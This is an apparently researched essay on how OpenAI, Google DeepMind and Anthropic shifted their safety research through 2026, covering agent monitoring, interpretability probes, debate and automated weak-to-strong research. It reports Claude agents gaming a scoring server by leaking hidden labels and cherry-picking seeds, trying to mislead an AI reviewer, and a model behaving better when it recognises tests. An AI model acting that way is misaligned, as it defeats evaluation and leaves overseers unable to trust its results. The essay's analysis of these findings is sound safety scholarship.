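Growth is easiest to see in monitoring. Bot Mutiny reported that by October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records for signs of unintended agent activity, on top of the running cost of monitoring its internal agents. At that rate, a full year would cost over $180 million, though the review should end at some point. But OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, and most of this spending came after the Hugging Face attack more than two years later, so the attack explains the spending much better than the claim that OpenAI reallocated Superalignment's resources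 does.

So OpenAI passes the test for monitoring, but it acted late and under pressure. For evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the public record shows that the team has repeatedly changed leaders and that there is a dispute over whether it still exists. It shows no clear gain in staff or authority. OpenAI may have added many testers without announcing it, in which case publishing the numbers could strengthen its case considerably.

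### Integrated or separate safety teams

According to the Chinese news site IT Home (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson explained the July merger to Business Insider by saying that good safety decisions require understanding what models can do, and good research decisions require understanding their effects on safety. Glaese's job included bringing safety work further into the research teams.

Monitorability has declined partly because of pretraining and model design, so it could be right to have safety researchers work with the designers. By the time a separate safety team tests the finished model, the company has already spent the money and is unlikely to start again. A researcher who works with the designers could object before the model is trained. The Alignment Oversight team likewise needs access to training runs and real users' work to build useful tools.

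Integration also makes it easier to neglect safety work without anyone deciding to. A manager with a launch in three weeks can ask a safety researcher to help with the product, then do the same before the next launch. If the researcher belongs to a separate team with its own budget, the manager has to ask for that time openly, and someone can refuse. OpenAI's job posting for a *Research Program Manager, Alignment* describes a role that includes taking on safety priorities that "don't otherwise have an owner". Most fast-moving organizations have such gaps, but the gaps are more likely when responsibility is spread across many teams.

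The case for separation is stronger for the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. Researchers developing an alignment method benefit greatly from working alongside the people who train the models. Evaluators need access too, but their usefulness depends on being able to report unwelcome results. Combining both groups under Glaese gives the alignment researchers the benefits of integration but puts the evaluators' independence at risk. OpenAI has other checks, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, to which the dismissed researchers addressed their letter.

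Outside assessors could restore some of the lost independence. On 12 September 2026, Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Three days earlier, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had published a letter to him citing reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its rogue agents. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of the company's models. METR's inclusion is somewhat reassuring because the three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR.

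Many of the safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access is narrower than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. He noticed that the company presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Altman and Brockman similarly left out the 20% promise of 2023 when they defended the company's record.

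The strongest evidence that integration is working would be a case in which safety staff delayed or changed a model against the wishes of the people building it, and OpenAI described the disagreement in the model's safety report. Another good sign would be if the company set aside computing power for safety work and research managers could not take it back at the next budget review. If integration is failing, testing time before each launch will probably shrink, and the evaluations of biological, cyber and self-improvement risks will become less thorough or less consistent with one another. Former members of the separate teams will gradually move into product work. The outside assessors could document much of this if OpenAI lets them publish findings it dislikes.

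## Google DeepMind's move to work that helps current models

Google DeepMind has explained its changes of plan more fully than OpenAI. In 2025 its interpretability researchers stopped most of their work on sparse autoencoders, a tool they had spent much of the previous year on, and published the disappointing results. By July 2026 the larger group they belong to, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, had shifted some of its effort from ideas meant for superintelligence to Google's current Gemini models. The researchers had experimental evidence for dropping sparse autoencoders, but the case for working on Gemini is mostly an argument about which future systems today's research can help with.

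### How sparse autoencoders failed their tests

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The single neurons that produce these numbers are hard to interpret because many of them respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to separate these mixed meanings. Researchers train it to describe each set of activations using only a few entries from a long list of features (about 131,000 in some of Google DeepMind's experiments), and then to rebuild the original activations from those entries. Because so few features can be active at once, each should represent a single concept that people can recognize, such as profanity or a question.

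Researchers mostly judged these tools by how accurately they rebuilt the activations with a given number of features. That score doesn't show whether the features are the ones the model uses, and nobody has a list of the true features to compare them with. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda (2025), said he had learned little from the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve such scores, and more once it started asking what the features were good for.

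Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of the same team, reported one such test in March 2025. They wanted to detect when a user was asking a model for help with something harmful, even if the request included a *jailbreak*, text designed to get past the model's safety training. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and flags the prompt if the total is high. Because it can use every activation, it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The team expected a probe restricted to a few readable features to avoid relying on such patterns and to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

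They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 similar ones and then tried them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. The last set included two jailbreaks that weren't in the training data and new ways of making a dangerous-looking prompt harmless. For example, some training prompts asked the model only to count the words in a dangerous request, while prompts in the last set asked it to repeat the request in capital letters. The probes read the activations of a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model.

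The team scored each probe by how likely it was to rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training examples and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, where the team had expected them to have the advantage. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

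One reason may be that the autoencoders lose information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on activations rebuilt by the autoencoders instead of the originals, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The larger drop matters because a safety monitor has to handle users who try something new.

The test was poorly suited to showing any advantage the autoencoders might have, because the ordinary probe was already nearly perfect. The autoencoders also helped the probe they were being compared with, by revealing a flaw in its training data. The researchers noticed a feature that tracked question marks and realized that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by spotting questions. They corrected the data, which probably improved the ordinary probe's results on unfamiliar prompts.

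Smith and colleagues didn't think their own results were enough to justify a change of direction, so they also relied on disappointing results from other projects. Farrell and colleagues had tested autoencoders for unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and Wu and colleagues had tested them for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied probes on many datasets and found that simple methods could match autoencoder features even at exposing faulty data. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent check on the team. Smith and colleagues also mentioned a contrary result from Anthropic, whose researchers had found autoencoders slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting misuse related to biology.

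Later work has mostly supported the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well while missing almost all of the true features, as Nanda had suspected.

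The team did not give up the tool entirely. Nanda said autoencoders were "pretty great" for suggesting explanations a researcher hadn't thought of, but did worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knew which concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2026 paper *Position* and use it to reconcile the good and bad results. Google DeepMind has since released autoencoders for a newer model, Gemma 3, so that outsiders can continue the research.

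Smith and colleagues also said they might return to the method if they saw a particularly important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the method's main flaws, but they set no threshold for either. Still, most labs say less than this when they drop a line of research, and the team had tried the method seriously for most of a year.

### The end of full reverse-engineering

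In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a neural network. It planned to choose problems that mattered for making AGI go well, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones.

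The team's first reason was that reverse-engineering models had produced disappointing results, at Google and elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and most interpretability methods struggled with models that reason at length or act as agents. Better test cases had also become available. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's activations differed between one prompt about being tested and one about real use. When they subtracted that difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method. Researchers could hardly have run the experiment a few years earlier, because models before 2025 showed little sign of noticing when they were being tested.

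The team's other reason was that AGI might be only two to five years away, so it particularly valued research that would pay off in that time. But it argued that frequent feedback speeds up research even if AGI is 20 years away, so the case for proxy tasks doesn't depend entirely on AGI being close.

In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important scientific discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

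By favoring work that helps current models, DeepMind might pass over methods that could help with later ones. The linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly but revealed little about how the model represents harm. If a later model represents harm differently, the probe may start to miss dangerous requests, and the engineers who rely on it may not know why. A method that explained the representation might help them, but in March 2025 it would have done worse than the probe at detecting harmful requests.

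Google DeepMind also described work that supports Ngo's objection. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, explores first and usually uses objective tasks only to check its findings. One of its projects began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is and continued for a month or two without a clear goal. It eventually produced a way to adjust that character inside the model, which might help against jailbreaks. Google DeepMind's researchers try to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. They acknowledged that the Anthropic project might not have succeeded if it had started with proxy tasks, but thought that Lindsey's team had unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

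They also partly answered Ngo by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding. For instance, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. A method that really explains the model should help them. The team accepted that undirected research might still produce the biggest breakthroughs and wanted part of the field to continue it. They reported that members of the team disagreed about how much of it to do.

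One team's decision to stop the ambitious research is not much of a loss if other groups continue it, but Google DeepMind called on other researchers to follow its example. Shah and Farquhar believe the change significantly influenced outside interpretability work, so if the team was wrong, its mistake may have spread well beyond Google.

### New evidence that neurons are readable

In 2026 several groups reported that individual neurons are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its own best-known evidence and that a network's neurons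 had been mostly understandable all along.

Cammarata had been one of the pessimists. A project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in 2023, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. He says a neuron's job spreads to neighbouring ideas during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron mixed unrelated things. He also says the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

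Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggests the same thing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

If these findings are right, they strengthen the case against sparse autoencoders, because researchers have less need for a second network to interpret one that is already readable. But they weaken the case for giving up on understanding models thoroughly. The ambitious research may have gone badly because the tools were poor, in which case Google DeepMind abandoned it about a year before better ones appeared.

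That conclusion may be premature. According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review quoted two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. His colleagues have since published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

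A researcher might understand every neuron in a large model and still be unable to follow how thousands of them produce one prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

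The practical results are closer to what Google DeepMind found in 2025. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and they also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model. Google DeepMind said it would judge ambitious research on tasks of this kind, so the team could return to studying neurons without lowering its standards.

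None of this was known in March 2025, so it can't show that the team decided badly at the time. But how the team responds will be a good test of whether it meant what it said about following the evidence. Shah and Farquhar's summary came out three months before Cammarata's essay, so we can't infer anything from its omission of his findings. If the team's next account also ignores them without giving a reason, motivated updating would become a more likely explanation for its turn away from basic understanding.

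### The turn towards Gemini

In their July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar described a change that went beyond interpretability. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team used to prefer conceptual approaches that it thought could scale to superintelligence. It avoided Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. In an area called *Deep Alignment*, the team now looks for projects likely to carry over to future systems, then works with the Gemini teams to put them into the product. The projects so far include studies of which part of Gemini's later training gives the model its safety properties and why simple filters on the training data fail to improve those properties.

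Shah and Farquhar gave three reasons. They think today's models probably resemble the systems that will be able to substantially speed up AI research, so progress on aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over. They also think what happens to current models may affect the alignment of later ones. For example, models happen to write their reasoning in language that people can follow, and a lab that let this lapse might find it hard to restore. Finally, if timelines are short, a Gemini model released soon could start to drive AI research, and Google would need to have aligned that model.

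The argument from resemblance is the easiest to check. If a training method makes one Gemini model better behaved, the team can test whether it still works on the next. Success across several successive models would be good evidence that the research transfers, at least when the models differ only modestly in capability. Shah and Farquhar reported no such comparison, and nobody can yet test the largest jump, from models that people can supervise to models that they can't.

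The team judged that the newer work was more likely to matter, but none of the three reasons is a finding that the older, more conceptual research had failed. The autoencoder researchers, by contrast, had made a prediction that turned out wrong.

The team does seem to have prepared for this judgement. In 2024, one member explained why safety work that could be tested immediately shouldn't be the team's main activity. The member guessed that focusing only on such work would make research about ten times slower, but said this applied "at least while models are still not that capable". Models have since become far more capable, so the team's 2026 explanation fits that condition. The condition was vague, and one person's comment isn't a policy, but the comment makes it less likely that the team invented the explanation to suit Google.

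Some of the theoretical research has continued, including work with no obvious use in the next Gemini release. For example, one group in the team proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that researchers can recover this model by studying the agent's behaviour.

### Debate research continues out of sight

Shah and Farquhar say most of the amplified oversight team is working on debate experiments, but these were still unpublished in July 2026. The experiments may have gone badly, they may be unfinished, or Google may want to keep them from competitors. The team is less likely to have dropped debate under the new approach, since Shah and Farquhar would have had to mislead readers about work that their own colleagues could see. The team also published unwelcome results on debate in 2024 and on autoencoders in 2025, so it would probably admit to dropping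 debate.

The theoretical work on debate is public and deals with *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw by breaking an easy question into many hard ones. Suppose a debater claims that a program is safe because each of its 100 parts is safe, but one part is not. The parts are so complicated that neither debater can tell which one is unsafe. In older versions of debate, the opponent has to choose one part to dispute. The opponent will probably choose a safe part and lose, and the judge will accept the false claim.

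In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent instead assigns a probability to each claim, such as a 99% chance that each part is safe. If the parts are independent, the chance that all 100 are safe is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the debater has not shown that the program is safe. To win, the dishonest debater would have to identify an unreasonable probability, but it can't because its own obfuscation prevents it from telling which parts are sound. An honest debater with a clear argument should be able to identify which parts deserve more than 99% and explain why.

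This is progress on one known weakness of debate, but it doesn't solve the problem the team found in its 2024 experiments, where weak AI judges gained nothing from many of the debates. In a related study by the team, people checking facts in an AI's answers did much better when an AI gave them evidence. When it also gave them its reasoning and its level of confidence, they could come to trust it too much, and their accuracy fell.

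The team has also studied a method that requires less of the overseer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may learn to take a harmless-looking step because it lets the model cheat its way to a reward later. *Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) removes that incentive by rewarding each step according to whether the overseer approves of where it seems to lead, regardless of the eventual outcome. The model can still learn long plans if the overseer can see their point. Like debate, this research is about supervising systems that are hard for people to judge, so at least part of the older agenda has continued since the team turned to Gemini.

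### Whether the work stayed within safety

The interpretability team stayed in safety research after it dropped autoencoders. Its researchers went on to study how training changes a model, investigate suspicious behaviour and build probes that help protect Gemini from misuse. The move is one of the best-documented examples of justified reallocation at the three labs, because the negative experiments came first, the team published its reasons, and the earlier method had been properly tested.

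The growth of the wider team also counts against neglect. In August 2024 the team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, so it nearly doubled in 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90). It had 30 to 50 people by then, depending on who is counted as a member, which suggests it had 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. These numbers exclude people working on the safety of Google's existing products.

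But the team grew while it was still working on autoencoders and conceptual alignment, before both changes of direction. The growth therefore doesn't show how many people worked on each topic afterwards. The team was still hiring in July 2026. By then its work on severe risks had spread to many other teams at Google, so even an up-to-date headcount for the AGI Safety and Alignment Team would leave out much of that work.

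### Pressure from the product

The turn to Gemini is harder to assess because the new work also helps Google sell Gemini. The team once avoided the product's priorities but now puts much of its research into the product, a change that began while the company was under considerable pressure. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines in recent months and that Google DeepMind was struggling to keep its best researchers. Neglect could occur even if no one cut the safety team, because its managers might find that projects useful to Gemini were easier to get approved.

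The interpretability researchers had expected this suspicion. In their 2025 post they denied trying to prove themselves useful to Google, and said they had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact as they saw it. They probably meant it, but people who had changed their minds for convenient reasons would say the same just as sincerely. Their better argument was that Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, none of whom worked at an AGI company, had reached similar conclusions. Steinhardt later co-wrote Arora and colleagues' paper on neurons, so his support for practical tests evidently didn't stop him from studying how models work inside.

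The team has also done things that could be inconvenient for Google. Shah and Farquhar say one of its main achievements was helping to persuade the industry to keep models' written reasoning readable. That norm restricts how a company can train its models and perhaps how it can design them, so a team that cared only about being useful to Gemini would have had little reason to promote it.

The account of the July change comes almost entirely from the people who made it. They did not say how many researchers had moved to Gemini work or which conceptual projects had lost staff. For now, the move looks like a reasonable change of view that also suited the company, and the public evidence can't show how much the company's interests contributed.

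In August 2026, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis handed over its daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis said he would continue to advise him. Employees told Fortune that the reshuffle shifted power back to Google's headquarters in California. The reshuffle came after the July summary, so it can't explain the safety team's turn to Gemini, but it could make it harder for the team to reverse that change.

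Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving a team of about 90 people working on AI responsibility out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs organization, which handles lobbying and public policy. According to the summary by Shopifreaks (2026), the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in Google DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

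DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, among others, repeat the story but add little to the Journal's reporting. The DIGITIMES headline could mislead readers, because the team being moved, the responsibility team, is separate from the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. None of these accounts suggests that Shah and Farquhar's researchers were moving too, so the transfer is weak evidence about why Google DeepMind changed its alignment research.

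It is better evidence of how Google treats safety testing. In April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving its Responsible AI research teams *into* Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". These may not have been the same people, but the reasoning applies equally well to a team that tests whether Gemini can help with biological weapons. Google would have to explain why being close to the models mattered in 2024 and matters less now, when the models are more dangerous. Much depends on whether the testers keep their access to Gemini models during development. If they see each model only shortly before its release, they will have little time to find a serious problem and little chance of getting it fixed.

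## Weak-to-strong research at Anthropic, done by AI

Google DeepMind preferred debate to weak-to-strong generalization, and OpenAI closed the team that had introduced the idea. Research on it continued at Anthropic, where two people who had co-written OpenAI's 2023 paper helped hand the experiments to AI agents. If Anthropic has found a cheaper and faster way to pursue the same idea, the field may have lost little when OpenAI closed its team. That depends on how promising the idea looked in 2023 and how much Anthropic has put into it since.

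### What OpenAI found in 2023

Burns and colleagues got very different results on three kinds of task. For the language tasks, they used 22 standard tests of skills such as common sense, ethics and judging the mood of a text. When their smallest model taught GPT-4, plain training on the small model's labels recovered a median of about 25% of the gap. When the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels, the median rose to nearly 80%.

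On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 0.4 when the teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. It also fell as the student grew, which is a problem for a method meant for superhuman models. Using a chain of models, each teaching a somewhat larger one, improved the chess results but made little difference on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

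In *reward modelling*, a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. RLHF uses such a model to score answers during training, so this task was the closest to how labs align their systems, but it also had the worst results. The strong model usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when its teacher wasn't much weaker. Training the strong model beforehand on the text of the conversations, without the ratings, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

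One problem was that the students learned their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the errors. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warned that this might not last. Their students had not been trained to imitate small models, whereas future systems will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and may reproduce human errors very easily.

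The researchers called their results "highly encouraging" but didn't recommend any of the methods for practical use, because none worked consistently in every setting. That assessment seems about right. The work was worth continuing because the students beat their teachers almost everywhere, one simple change had a large effect, and anyone can run such experiments without human raters or a frontier model. The reward-modelling results were too poor for labs to rely on the idea yet. A lab could sensibly have ranked it below debate, but it's hard to find anything in the paper that would justify stopping the research.

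Other researchers continued the work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical study, traces the method's limits mainly to the quality of the weak teacher and to the training objective. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the student can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also warns against training the student for too long, which fits the decline Burns and colleagues saw.

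### Nine AI researchers and a scoring server

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given the problem to a team of AI agents. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two of the five authors, had worked on the 2023 paper at OpenAI.

The researchers chose a task similar to the one with the worst results in 2023, predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. The teacher was an open Chinese model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. Both are small by current standards, so a training run took less than two hours. To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

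Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and could post findings to a shared forum. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of training examples. The agent then devised a method, wrote the code, trained the student and used it to predict the answers to the test questions. The researchers had removed all the correct labels from the sandboxes, so to find out how well a method worked, an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. It could do this any number of times.

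After five days, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. They worked for 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each, and cost roughly $18,000 in computing and model use. Anthropic later paid human safety researchers $150 an hour for a similar study. At that rate, $18,000 would buy 120 hours of work.

The comparison with the human baseline is uneven, though. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they worked 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Wen and colleagues had also broadened the rules since 2023 to allow methods that draw out the strong model's abilities without relying on generalization from the teacher. The result shows that agents can do a great deal of useful searching for very little money, but not that an hour of Claude's research is worth more than an hour of a person's.

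One of their methods, *Overlap Density*, is a way to decide which of the weak teacher's labels to trust. The strong model represents each training example as a list of numbers, with similar lists for examples it treats as similar. For each example, the method finds the most similar ones and checks the teacher's labels for them. If nearly all of them have the same label as the example, the teacher probably applies a consistent rule to such cases, but if the labels are mixed, it may be labelling them at random.

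The method also checks whether a simple classifier could have predicted the label from the strong model's numbers, and whether the training set contains many similar examples. It favours labels that the teacher gave with moderate confidence, because high confidence can mean the teacher is using a shortcut. It adds up these scores, keeps the highest-scoring half of the examples and trains the strong model on the teacher's labels for only that half. This reached a PGR of 0.75.

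Overlap Density should be good at removing haphazard errors, but it could miss consistent ones. If the teacher always preferred the longer answer, for instance, similar examples would tend to have the same wrong label, and the method would have no basis for detecting the error. Human judges probably make many consistent errors, so a method that corrects a small model's mistakes may work less well on theirs.

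### How much of the result carried over

The agents repeatedly tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best by chance and used it to train the next one. Others extracted hidden labels from the server by changing their prediction for one question at a time and checking whether the score went up. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task where the student had to judge whether programs worked, agents ran the programs instead.

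None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting how often agents could use the server helped only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Anthropic's own summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. But even honest agents chose methods by their scores on the test questions, so 0.97 probably overestimates how well the winning method works on new questions.

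A fairer test applied the methods to mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to the methods' settings. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were poor on coding.

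Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* focused on this finding, with a headline saying that the results had vanished in production.

The Decoder and Anthropic's summary describe the method in this trial as the agents' best, but Wen and colleagues report that it scored 0.78 in the original experiment. There is therefore no public result for the 0.97 method on a production model. The tested method uses the strong model's own preference between two answers to find where the teacher is wrong, and Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspected that their way of eliciting these preferences was too crude. A single trial is weak evidence against the approach, but so far all the evidence for it comes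 from small models.

Like any test that uses PGR, the experiment also needed correct answers to score against. Anthropic acknowledged that having a clear score made the problem unusually well suited to automation. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge research that has no clear score.

### The August follow-up

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader job in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each of ten common faults in AI models, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it. They worked on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt could use one chip for about 30 minutes. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the tests, and the researchers rejected any method that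 significantly reduced the model's general ability.

A method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, averaged over three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another would score 60% (√(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6), and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero regardless of its result on the other.

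| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests that users have disguised | 67% |
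| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

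For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of around 150 attempts.

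Anthropic's summary of the study makes the agents' advantage over people look larger than it was. A chart compares 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for people, but the 85% averages the agents' best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all the human proposals. The agents' best method was only about a fifth better than the best human one. Still, agents that started from a researcher's idea did not do measurably better than agents that chose their own.

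The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic called this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

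That figure needs a lot of qualification. Sonnet 5 was optimizing its score on the same automated audit that the researchers used to compare the two models, and the audit covered only the ten faults, while Anthropic's usual training has to deal with many others. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the test provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger model.

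An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve each plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these 39 attempts. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. A count like this will be less reassuring if later models reveal less.

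### Reallocation, or a small side project

The April study looks like justified reallocation. Automating alignment research was already part of Leike's plan in 2022, so it wasn't invented later to explain a change at Anthropic. The agents also worked on weak-to-strong supervision itself, so automation continued the earlier research instead of replacing it. Some of the people are also the same, which is better evidence of continuity than a similar project title would be.

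The August study continues the weak-to-strong work less directly. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing benchmarks can measure, and contrasted them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. Fixing jailbreaks and hallucinations in today's models is useful, but closer to a near-term safeguard than to the problem Burns and colleagues studied. The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 is still connected to that problem.

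Wen and colleagues argued for automating work on well-specified problems because it frees people to work on the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement. If that is Anthropic's reason, its researchers should increasingly publish on problems without a clear score, which outsiders can check. The next automated study covered more problems with clear scores. This is weak evidence against the explanation, though four months is a short time in which to judge it.

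Motivated updating is possible here too. A study in which Claude outperforms human researchers is good publicity for Claude, and better research agents are useful to Anthropic for much more than safety. But the company also published the failed production trial and a detailed account of the cheating, which it could have left out if it only wanted publicity.

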